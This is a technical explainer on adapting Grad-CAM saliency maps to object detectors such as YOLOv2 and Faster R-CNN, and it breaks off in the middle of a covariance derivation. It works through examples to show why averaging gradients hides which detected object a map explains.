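# Grad-CAM for object detectors: averaged gradients, element-wise gradients and the use of context

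## Saliency maps and what an object detector computes

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows which regions influenced a neural network's output. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most popular ways to make one. It was built for image classifiers, which name what a picture contains. Object detectors find each object, put a box around it and name it, so one street scene can yield dozens of separate results. A classifier-style heat map does not show which of those results it explains, and several research groups have modified Grad-CAM to show this. Interest in the problem is recent. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, counted 1,070 Google Scholar results from 2022 for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection", and 3,680 from 2024. These counts are a crude measure of interest because a keyword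 search also picks up papers that barely touch the subject.

### Feature maps, receptive fields and gradients

These networks are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Each feature map is one channel of the layer, and A_k is the feature map of channel k. A layer often has hundreds of channels.

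Take a photograph of 96 × 96 pixels with one dog in the top left corner, a second dog in the bottom right and grass everywhere else. A network that shrinks its input by a factor of 32 turns this photograph into feature maps of 3 × 3 positions. Suppose that channel 1, after training, gives high numbers where there is fur. Its feature map might be

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

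with the first dog at the 5 and the second at the 4.

The 5 can depend on more of the image than the top left 32 × 32 pixels, because every layer combines neighbouring positions of the layer before it. The part of the image that can affect a number is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector in which neighbouring positions of the feature map lie 16 pixels apart, but a window of 3 × 3 positions has a receptive field 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the underlying network. In the small photograph, the receptive field of the top left position could easily include the second dog. A 3 × 3 grid enlarged and laid over the picture therefore shows locations only roughly.

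The gradient comes in once someone has picked a single output number to explain, the target score Y. If raising the top left entry of A_1 from 5 to 5.1 lifts the target score by 0.06, the derivative at that position is about 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives this derivative for every position of every channel. For channel k the results form a grid of the same size as A_k, the gradient map ∂Y/∂A_k. Together the gradient maps predict the effect of small changes:

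$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}} \, \Delta A_{k,ij}$$

The gradient is only reliable for small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing a dog from the picture. Grad-CAM and related methods all combine feature maps with some version of the gradient maps, and they differ mainly in how they process the gradients beforehand.

### One score per class, or many boxes

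A classifier gives one score per class for the whole image. For the photograph above it gives a single score for "dog", whether there are two dogs or one. Many classifiers reach that score by global average pooling, which replaces a whole grid by its mean. If the dog score contains 0.9 times the mean of A_1, all nine positions raise the score at the same rate, 0.9 / 9 = 0.1. A detector has a separate dog score for each box, and the gradient map for the first dog's box might look quite different:

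$$\text{classifier: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{first dog's box: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

How uneven the second kind of map is depends on how the detector ties scores to places.

One-stage detectors go from feature maps to boxes in a single step. The best known is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*. YOLO divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains the object's centre. Each cell predicts a probability for each class and a fixed number of boxes. Each box has five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence that the box contains an object and fits it well. For PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, the grid has 7 × 7 cells with two boxes each, which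 gives 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per image.

*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) uses a reduced version with a 3 × 3 grid, one box per cell and three classes, so each cell outputs eight numbers. For the two-dog photograph, the top left cell might give a confidence of 0.9 and a dog probability of 0.95. The class score of its box would then be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The bottom right cell produces its own box and score for the second dog, and the other seven cells should give confidences near zero.

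The second version, YOLOv2, described in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), shrinks a 416-pixel image to a feature map of 13 × 13 positions and predicts five boxes at each, 845 in all. Each box has its own class probabilities, whereas the boxes of one cell in the original YOLO shared a set. YOLOv2 also removes the fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every position. Its detection head, the last layers that turn feature maps into boxes and class scores, has three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and one with 1 × 1 filters. Three 3 × 3 filters in a row reach three positions in each direction, so a box's class score can depend on at most a 7 × 7 patch of the feature map that enters the head. The score's gradient map at that feature map is zero outside the patch.

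Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage slides a small network over a feature map that both stages share. At each position, the network scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes for whether they contain any object, and adjusts their edges. A 1000 × 600 pixel image has about 20,000 reference boxes. Ren and colleagues passed only the 300 best proposals to the second stage in their main tests.

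The second stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). Proposed regions differ in size, but the layers after them need an input of fixed size. Region pooling therefore lays a coarse grid, for example 7 × 7, over the region's part of the feature map and keeps only the largest number in each grid cell, separately for every channel. A region of 14 × 21 positions splits into 49 blocks of 2 × 3, so 294 numbers per channel become 49. Fully connected layers then turn the pooled numbers into a probability for each class, plus one for "background", and into corrections to the box.

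In Girshick's backward pass, each block sends a gradient only to the position that supplied its largest number. For a fixed region, the gradient of its class score with respect to the shared feature map is therefore zero outside the region, and at most 49 of the 294 positions inside it are non-zero in any channel. The detector may still have used the rest of the image. Girshick notes that a region's receptive field is often the entire image, so the numbers inside the region may already carry information about its context, the image content outside the object's box.

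Both designs produce far more boxes than there are objects. The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. This measure is strict. If one of two equal squares is shifted half a width to the side of the other, they share half their area but their IoU is only one third. Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that are left.

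Researchers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarises the trade-off for one class between precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. mAP is the mean over classes. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box reaches a chosen threshold, which strongly affects the score. On COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes, Redmon and Farhadi report an mAP of 44.0 for YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.5, but 21.6 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

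### The question for a detector's map

A saliency map for a detector has to show which image regions raised the score of a given box. This makes it instance-specific, meaning that it marks evidence for one detected object, whereas a class-specific map marks evidence for a class anywhere in the image. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) illustrates the difference with a photograph of two Labradors, for which a classifier yields one map for the class and a detector yields one map per dog. Zhao and Chan (2023) show in *ODAM* that when Grad-CAM is applied to a detector's box around one person, the map highlights all the people in the picture.

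Zhao and Chan treat a prediction as a class score and four box coordinates, any of which can serve as the target Y. A map for the left edge of a box may differ from a map for its class.

A saliency map can show which parts of an image helped a detector find an object. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) address the objection that a detector hardly needs such a map because it already draws a box around the object. Their method, D-RISE, repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the detections change. They found that a tap outside the box helped a detector find a sink, and that a cat's face mattered more than its body. An instance-specific map can therefore mark areas outside an object's box and still explain the detection of that one object.

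### Testing whether a map is right

A saliency map can highlight a dog precisely without reflecting what the network computed, so a convincing map is weak evidence of its own faithfulness, which is how well it reflects that computation. The standard tests of faithfulness intervene on the image. *RISE* (2018) proposed two such tests for classifiers, and *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on them.

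Deletion removes pixels from the real image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the target score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, and a low value is good. Suppose someone blanks the two-dog photograph one patch at a time, in nine steps, and the first dog's box scores 0.9 until the top left patch is blanked and zero afterwards. A map that ranks this patch first gets an area of 0.9 / 9 = 0.1. A map that ranks the second dog first and this patch second gets 0.2. Insertion starts from an empty image, adds the highest-ranked pixels first and records how fast the score rises, so a high value is good.

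The two tests can disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins near the real image, while insertion begins far from it, with an arbitrary image such as plain black. Insertion tends to favor spread-out maps, because they add useful secondary detail early, while deletion tends to favor sharp ones.

Detectors are also harder to score because their boxes shift or vanish as pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues look for the remaining box that best matches the original and score the match by multiplying IoU, similarity of class probabilities and, where the detector supplies one, the probability that the box holds an object. Zhao and Chan track the predicted confidence, in per cent. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion value of 0.044 for D-RISE, while Zhao and Chan, running D-RISE on a different detector, report 73.35. Such numbers can rank methods within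 one paper, but comparing them between papers makes little sense.

The pointing game is a simpler test of whether the highest point of the map falls inside the annotated object. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses, and higher is better. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the test, counts a hit on any object of the class, so a map for one dog can peak on another and still score. For detectors, the highest point has to fall on the particular object being explained. Annotators' outlines are harder to hit than boxes. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, D-RISE scores 0.966 with boxes and 0.846 with outlines.

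Because the pointing game ignores everything except one point, *Score-CAM* (2019) added an energy-based form, which measures the share of the map's total that lies inside the box:

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

where L_ij is the map's value at position (i, j). High is again good. If A_1 itself served as the map for the first dog, with a box over the top left position only, it would win the pointing game but reach an energy share of just 5/12, or 42%. The gap can be much wider in practice. In the experiments of *G-CAME* (2023), which adapts this family of maps to detectors, D-RISE put its highest point inside the correct box 86% of the time but only 18.4% of its energy. G-CAME's own maps reached 98% and more than 65%.

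Both forms of the pointing game assume that the detector used only the object. If the detector used a tap to help find a sink, a faithful map will also mark the tap, which leaves a smaller share of its energy on the sink and lowers its score on the energy-based form.

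## Grad-CAM on image classifiers

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for classifiers that pass their last feature maps through global average pooling and then a single linear layer.

### CAM: a class score as a sum over positions

Pooling leaves one number per channel. The linear layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If w_k^c is the weight of channel k for class c, and Z is the number of positions in a feature map, the score of class c is

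$$Y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{k,ij}$$

A softmax function then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Linear layers usually add a constant, the bias, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification.

The formula contains only sums and fixed weights, so the order of summation is free. Summing over channels first gives

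$$Y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A_{k,ij}$$

The grid M^c is the class activation map. Its mean is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions.

Suppose that the network for the two-dog photograph has only two channels. The fur channel A_1 has a weight of 0.9 for "dog", and a grass channel A_2 has a weight of −0.3:

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = 0.9\,A_1 - 0.3\,A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0.3 & -0.9 \\ 0.3 & -0.9 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 0.3 & 3.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

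The nine numbers in the map add up to 5.4, so the dog score is 5.4 / 9 = 0.6. The first dog's position contributes 0.5 and the second dog's 0.4, while the four positions with only grass together subtract 0.4. The map correctly shows both dogs, since the classifier computed its one dog score from both.

The breakdown holds for the score before the softmax but not for the probability that comes out of it. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that, as a result, adding the same constant to every class's map changes the heatmaps but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the constant is 0.9, the dog map's peak rises from 4.5 to 5.4, and the weak positions beside the dogs rise from 0.3 to 1.2, which takes them from 7% of the peak to 22%.

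CAM also required changes to popular classifiers of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, which have several fully connected layers after their feature maps. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. VGG's error rate, the share of images for which its top prediction was wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

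In return, the networks could locate objects without being trained on annotated boxes. Zhou and colleagues kept the part of the map above 20% of its peak and drew a box around the largest connected region. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet, had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0%, meaning that for 43% of images none of its five best guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. A more elaborate way of choosing boxes gave an error of 37.1% on the test set. Among networks trained with annotated boxes, AlexNet had reached 34.2% and GoogLeNet 26.7%.

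### Building the Grad-CAM map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to make such maps for existing networks without rebuilding or retraining them. When several layers follow the feature maps, no single weight connects a channel to a class, so Grad-CAM computes a substitute weight from the gradient.

Grad-CAM first runs the image through the network, then computes the gradient maps of the score for a chosen class c by a backward pass. It uses the score before the softmax because the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, so a gradient of the probability would mix the effects of the two scores.

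The second step averages each gradient map over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}$$

If every position of A_k rose by the same small amount δ, the score would change by about Zα_k^c δ. The weight therefore measures how much the channel matters as a whole, and it treats the layers after the feature maps as linear. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) suggest that the average was probably modelled on the pooling in CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the maximum of each gradient map, which gave nearly the same localisation error (59.96%, against 59.65% for the average). Both versions keep one number per channel, so the comparison does not test whether one number is enough. A later variant, Grad-CAM++,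 gives positions different weights before summing them.

Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k \right)$$

The weight α_k^c has no spatial information, so the locations come from the feature maps. The ReLU removes negative values so that the map shows only what raised the score. Selvaraju and colleagues say these values probably belong to other classes in the picture. In their tests, removing the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also describe using the discarded values by reversing the sign of the gradients, which gives a map of regions whose removal should make the network more confident. In the two-dog photograph, that map would mark the grass.

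The resulting map has the same size as the feature maps, for example 14 × 14 for VGG-16, the 16-layer version of VGG. For display, software enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring positions, and scales its values to run from 0 to 1. Enlarging the map makes it look smoother but adds no detail, and scaling it removes information about how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign of robustness. It also means that a bright map can belong to a class with almost no predicted probability.

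Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer but usually uses the last, which is the deepest layer that still has a spatial grid. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers don't preserve position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 located the object progressively worse. In a ResNet with 200 layers, the maps were good throughout the final group of layers, which share one grid size, and failed in earlier groups with finer grids.

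None of these steps requires Y to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the words of an image caption and to answers to questions about a picture.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation much as Zhou and colleagues did, but cut the map at 15% of its peak. The task is weakly supervised because the network learned from class labels alone. The table gives their error rates, in per cent, for VGG-16 on ImageNet. CAM needed the rebuilt version of the network. "Pixel gradients" takes the gradient with respect to the image itself, and the pointing game was invented for c-MWP.

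| Method | Classification, top-1 | Localisation, top-1 | Localisation, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| CAM | 33.40 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Pixel gradients | 30.38 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| c-MWP | 30.38 | 70.92 | 63.04 |

Grad-CAM localises objects more accurately than CAM on the first guess, but less accurately on the best of five guesses. A localisation counts as correct only if the class is correct, so CAM's weaker classifier also lowers its score. Among the images that each network classified correctly on the first guess, Grad-CAM's box was correct for about 62% and CAM's for about 64%. Grad-CAM's maps were no better at placing boxes, and its advantage came from leaving the classifier unchanged.

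Localisation on ImageNet is also an easy test of whether a map can tell classes apart. Taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though it discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test does not fully capture how well a map separates classes.

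The Grad-CAM evaluation used a modified pointing game. Each method made a map for each of the network's top five predicted classes, and could reject a class if its map's peak fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. As in the original game, a peak on the wrong dog in an image with several could still count as a hit.

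Grad-CAM maps also helped train networks for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. An existing method used CAM maps as rough starting points for training a segmentation network. Replacing them with Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary VGG-16 raised the method's IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 from 44.6 to 49.6.

For their human studies, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method that passes back only positive gradients. Guided Backpropagation shows fine detail such as fur and stripes, but its pictures for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same. They multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the enlarged Grad-CAM map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 43 online workers pictures made from PASCAL VOC images with exactly two classes and asked which of the two classes each picture depicted. The study covered 90 image-class pairs,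 with nine answers for each picture. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Deconvolution, a similar pixel-level method, improved from 53.33% to 60.37% when combined with Grad-CAM. Guessing would be right half the time, so the pictures were still hard to read despite the clear gain.

In the study of trust, 54 workers compared AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate of the two at 79.09 mAP against 69.20. They saw one visualization from each network, only for images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM.

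Later work makes these two studies harder to interpret. Draelos and Carin cite experiments in which Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures after researchers randomised the network's parameters. Plain Grad-CAM passed the same check. The human studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, the less trustworthy version, so the workers may have been reacting partly to the design of the two networks and not to what they had learned.

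In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by covering patches of an image, recording how much the class score changed and comparing those changes with each method's map. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. A perfect match would give 1, so the best methods agreed only loosely with the effect of covering patches. Deeper networks were already replacing the ones used in these tests.

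The most practical demonstration of Grad-CAM was on a biased classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. The model did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was relying on gender. A count of the training images confirmed the imbalance, with men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 90% and the maps shifted to features such as the white coat and the stethoscope, which further supported the diagnosis.

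### When averaging loses nothing

On a network with the form that CAM needs, the gradient follows directly from the formula for the class score. Each A_{k,ij} appears in it once, multiplied by w_k^c / Z, so

$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{k,ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \quad \text{for every position } (i,j)$$

The right-hand side does not contain i or j. Every entry of the gradient map is the same number, and the mean of Z equal numbers is that number:

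$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot Z \cdot \frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z} \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{1}{Z} M^c \right)$$

Apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is CAM's map divided by Z, and scaling the maps for display removes this factor. A bias in the linear layer would not change this, since its derivative is zero. In the two-dog photograph, the gradient is 0.1 at all nine positions of the fur channel and about −0.033 at all nine positions of the grass channel. Grad-CAM gives 0.5 for the first dog and 0.4 for the second, while CAM gives 4.5 and 3.6. After scaling, both maps show 1 and 0.8.

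Several common classifiers have this form, including Network in Network and GoogLeNet, named by Zhou and colleagues, and ResNet, named by Kim and colleagues. The equality holds only at the last convolutional layer, because the convolutions after an earlier layer can treat its positions differently. For the unmodified GoogLeNet, Selvaraju and colleagues list identical localisation errors for Grad-CAM and CAM, 60.09% for the first guess and 49.34% for the best of five. These matching errors fit the proof but may not be independent evidence for it. The CAM figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who cut their maps at 20% of the peak, while Selvaraju and colleagues cut theirs at 15%. Two separate measurements with different cuts would be unlikely to agree to the second decimal.

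*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) uses the same fact. In its classifier, each class has its own set of feature maps, and the class score is the mean of all values in those maps. A plain average of the maps in a set then gives the Grad-CAM map for that class without a backward pass.

The argument does not need the layer after the pooling to be linear. Write F_k for the mean of A_k. If a score depends on the feature maps only through these means, the chain rule gives

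$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}} = \frac{1}{Z} \, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial F_k}$$

which is again the same at every position. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) derives a position-independent gradient for networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for comparison with other images, where a normalisation step follows the linear layer. With such extra steps the map may no longer add up to the score, but the averaging is not the cause.

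Max pooling shows what happens when the condition fails. As in Fast R-CNN's region pooling, the whole gradient goes to the position with the largest value, a contrast with average pooling that *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) points out. Suppose the two-dog classifier used the maximum of the fur channel, with the same weight of 0.9. Its gradient map would be

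$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean gradient is 0.1, as with average pooling, so Grad-CAM would give the fur channel the same weight as before and still show the second dog at 80% of the peak. But the second dog's activation could drop from 4 to 0 without changing the score, because the channel's maximum would still be 5. Averaging the gradient map removed this information.

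Averaging the gradients is therefore harmless if the score depends on each feature map only through its mean. This condition fails when fully connected layers directly follow the feature maps, as in AlexNet and VGG, because those layers can give every position its own weight. It also fails for a detector's class score for a single box.

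## DetGrad-CAM on YOLOv2: why averaging hides which object was detected

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) shows a Grad-CAM map for one YOLOv2 detection, the right-most of three boats in a photograph. The map marks all three boats.

Saha and colleagues were studying how detectors use context, because a pattern pasted into the corner of an image could stop YOLOv2 from detecting objects elsewhere in it. They wanted the map to show how much a single detection depended on its surroundings. For the right-most boat, those surroundings include the other two boats. If Grad-CAM marks every boat whichever one is the target, the map cannot show whether the detector used the other two to detect the right-most one.

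Saha and colleagues blame the averaging step. A detector learns to locate objects as well as classify them, so its gradients contain location information, and summing them over all positions removes it. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) gives the same reason why detectors' Grad-CAM maps highlight many areas that have little to do with the detected objects. Zhao and Chan add that Grad-CAM++ has the same weakness, because its weighted average still reduces each channel's gradients to one number.

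The lost location explains why Grad-CAM cannot single out the right-most boat, but not why all the boats should get the same map, since two boats could still have different average gradients. The maps should be the same because of how convolutional detectors compute their scores.

### Shared filters give every boat nearly the same average

A convolutional head applies the same filters at every position. The consequence is easiest to see in a head with a single linear layer. Let w_k(u) be the weight that the head gives to channel k at an offset u from the box's own cell, for example "one cell to the left". The class score of the box at position p is then

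$$Y_p = b + \sum_k \sum_u w_k(u)\, A_k(p+u)$$

where b is a constant. The gradient at any position q is the weight for the offset between q and the box:

$$\frac{\partial Y_p}{\partial A_k(q)} = w_k(q-p)$$

If the box moves three cells to the right, the whole gradient map moves three cells to the right and otherwise stays the same. The average over all Z positions is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_q w_k(q-p) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u w_k(u)$$

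and p has dropped out. Every box of the class gets the same weight for each channel. Grad-CAM multiplies these weights by the same feature maps, so every box of the class also gets the same map.

In a real detector, the equality is only approximate. YOLOv2's head has several layers with non-linear functions between them, so its gradients depend on the image as well as the filters. Two similar boats should produce similar gradients, but a sailing boat and a half-hidden dinghy might not. The final layer in Redmon and Farhadi's version for PASCAL VOC also has 125 filters, 25 for each of the five boxes that a cell predicts, so a tall boat and a wide one may get their scores from different filters.

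In YOLOv2, a cell's position affects its average gradient near the edge of the image. A class score can draw on a 7 × 7 patch, and only the central 49 of the 169 cells have their whole patch inside the grid. The other cells lose some of their gradient at the border, and the effect on the average depends on the size of the outer weights.

Two-stage detectors share weights differently. The second stage of Faster R-CNN applies the same fully connected layers to each proposed region after region pooling. The sum of a channel's gradients therefore has one term for each pooled block, regardless of the region's position or size, so two people in one photograph should again get similar averages.

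Semantic segmentation has a similar problem. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with the sum of the scores of chosen pixels, which can be a single pixel, the pixels of one object or the whole image. But the method still averages the gradients. With a linear convolutional head and no edge effects, choosing 100 pixels instead of one multiplies every weight by 100, and scaling the map for display removes that factor, so the map would look the same for one pixel as for all 100. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) fixes this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position, as Saha and colleagues did for detectors.

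The argument does not apply to transformer detectors such as DETR. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) describes these detectors as starting from a fixed set of learned vectors, the object queries, each of which leads to one box. A query collects information from every position of the feature map, with weights that depend on both the query and the image. Some later versions sample only a few positions per query. The gradient maps of two boats are then not shifted copies of each other, so their averages can differ. Averaging would still discard the location. *EIVE* builds each box's map from its query's weights instead of gradients, mainly to save computation.

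### A row of five cells

As a small example of the effect, suppose a feature map is a single row of five cells, with boats in cells 2 and 5. One channel responds to boats and another to water. The score of a box is twice the boat activation in its own cell plus the water activation in the cell to its left, so the detector uses a little context.

The first boat's box scores 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and so does the second boat's. The table lists the activations, the gradients of each box's score and the resulting maps.

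| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat channel | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Water channel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Boat gradient, first boat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water gradient, first boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat gradient, second boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Water gradient, second boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM map, either boat | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
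| Element-wise map, first boat | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element-wise map, second boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Grad-CAM's mean gradient is 2/5 = 0.4 in the boat channel and 1/5 = 0.2 in the water channel for both boats. Cells 2 and 5 therefore both get 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The map for the second boat is as bright on the first boat as on the second, although the second box's score would not change if the first boat disappeared. The map also gives cells 1 and 3 the same value as cell 4, the only cell whose water affected the second box's score.

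The element-wise map multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, then sums over the channels. For the second boat, it has values of 8 in cell 5 and 2 in cell 4, which together make up the score of 10.

Grad-CAM also gives cell 3, which has no boat, the same map as the two boats. The cell's box scores only 2 × 0 + 1 = 1, but its gradients have the same pattern as the first boat's, shifted by one cell, so their average is the same. The element-wise map for cell 3 has a 1 in cell 2 and zeros elsewhere.

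Treating such a Grad-CAM map as a record of what the detector used can lead to the wrong conclusion. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) applied ordinary Grad-CAM to detectors of corals and fish, and concluded from the coral maps that the models rely on features unrelated to the objects. But the study also found that the maps contradicted the detectors' measured performance. It attributed this to Grad-CAM, which is designed for a single class prediction, while YOLO has outputs for every grid cell. If the maps do not reflect how the detector works, bright areas away from the coral are poor evidence that the detector relied on those areas.

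### The DetGrad-CAM formula and its evidence

Saha and colleagues named their element-wise version DetGrad-CAM. For the score Y of one detected object, the map is

$$L = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k} \odot A_k \right)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The only change from Grad-CAM is that the gradient map keeps its grid. A strong activation far from the box adds nothing if the gradient there is zero.

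In the five-cell example, the map's values add up to the score because the head is linear and has no constant term. Draelos and Carin later proved that the values also add up to the score for certain classifiers. YOLOv2's head is not linear, so the values in a DetGrad-CAM map may not add up to the box's score.

Saha and colleagues support the formula with a figure. For one detected object in each of several images, it shows the Grad-CAM and DetGrad-CAM maps from YOLOv2, along with maps from a version of the detector they trained to use less context. They judge DetGrad-CAM to be the better explanation, but they did not test the maps with the pointing game, deletion or insertion. They name the 16th layer of YOLOv2 for the training method, but do not name the layer that the maps come from.

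The figure is stronger evidence against Grad-CAM than for DetGrad-CAM. One clear failure is enough to show that Grad-CAM's maps are not instance-specific. But an element-wise map made where the feature maps enter YOLOv2's head has to stay inside the 7 × 7 patch around the box's cell, even if the filters have random weights and the detector recognises nothing. A map on the correct boat therefore shows that DetGrad-CAM kept the location, but not that it correctly identified what the detector used within the patch.

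DetGrad-CAM can also understate context. If the right-most boat's cell already carries information about the other boats at a late layer, a map made at that layer would place that information on the right-most boat. Saha and colleagues note that the receptive fields of YOLO's outputs span the whole image. Covering the other boats and running the detector again would show more directly whether they affected the detection.

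Zhao and Chan describe the explanations in this study as still category-specific. This is true of the Grad-CAM maps but not of DetGrad-CAM, which uses a separate gradient for every position and so can give two boats different maps. Zhao and Chan's own method, ODAM, also multiplies gradients and activations element by element, but smooths the gradients first.

### Covariance and the gap between the two maps

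The difference between the two methods has a simple form. Write g_k for the gradient map of channel k, and put a bar over a symbol for its mean over all positions. Before the ReLU, the element-wise map minus the Grad-CAM map at position (i, j) is

$$D_{ij} = \sum_k \left( g_{k,ij} - \bar g_k \right) A_{k,ij}$$

Adding this up over all positions gives

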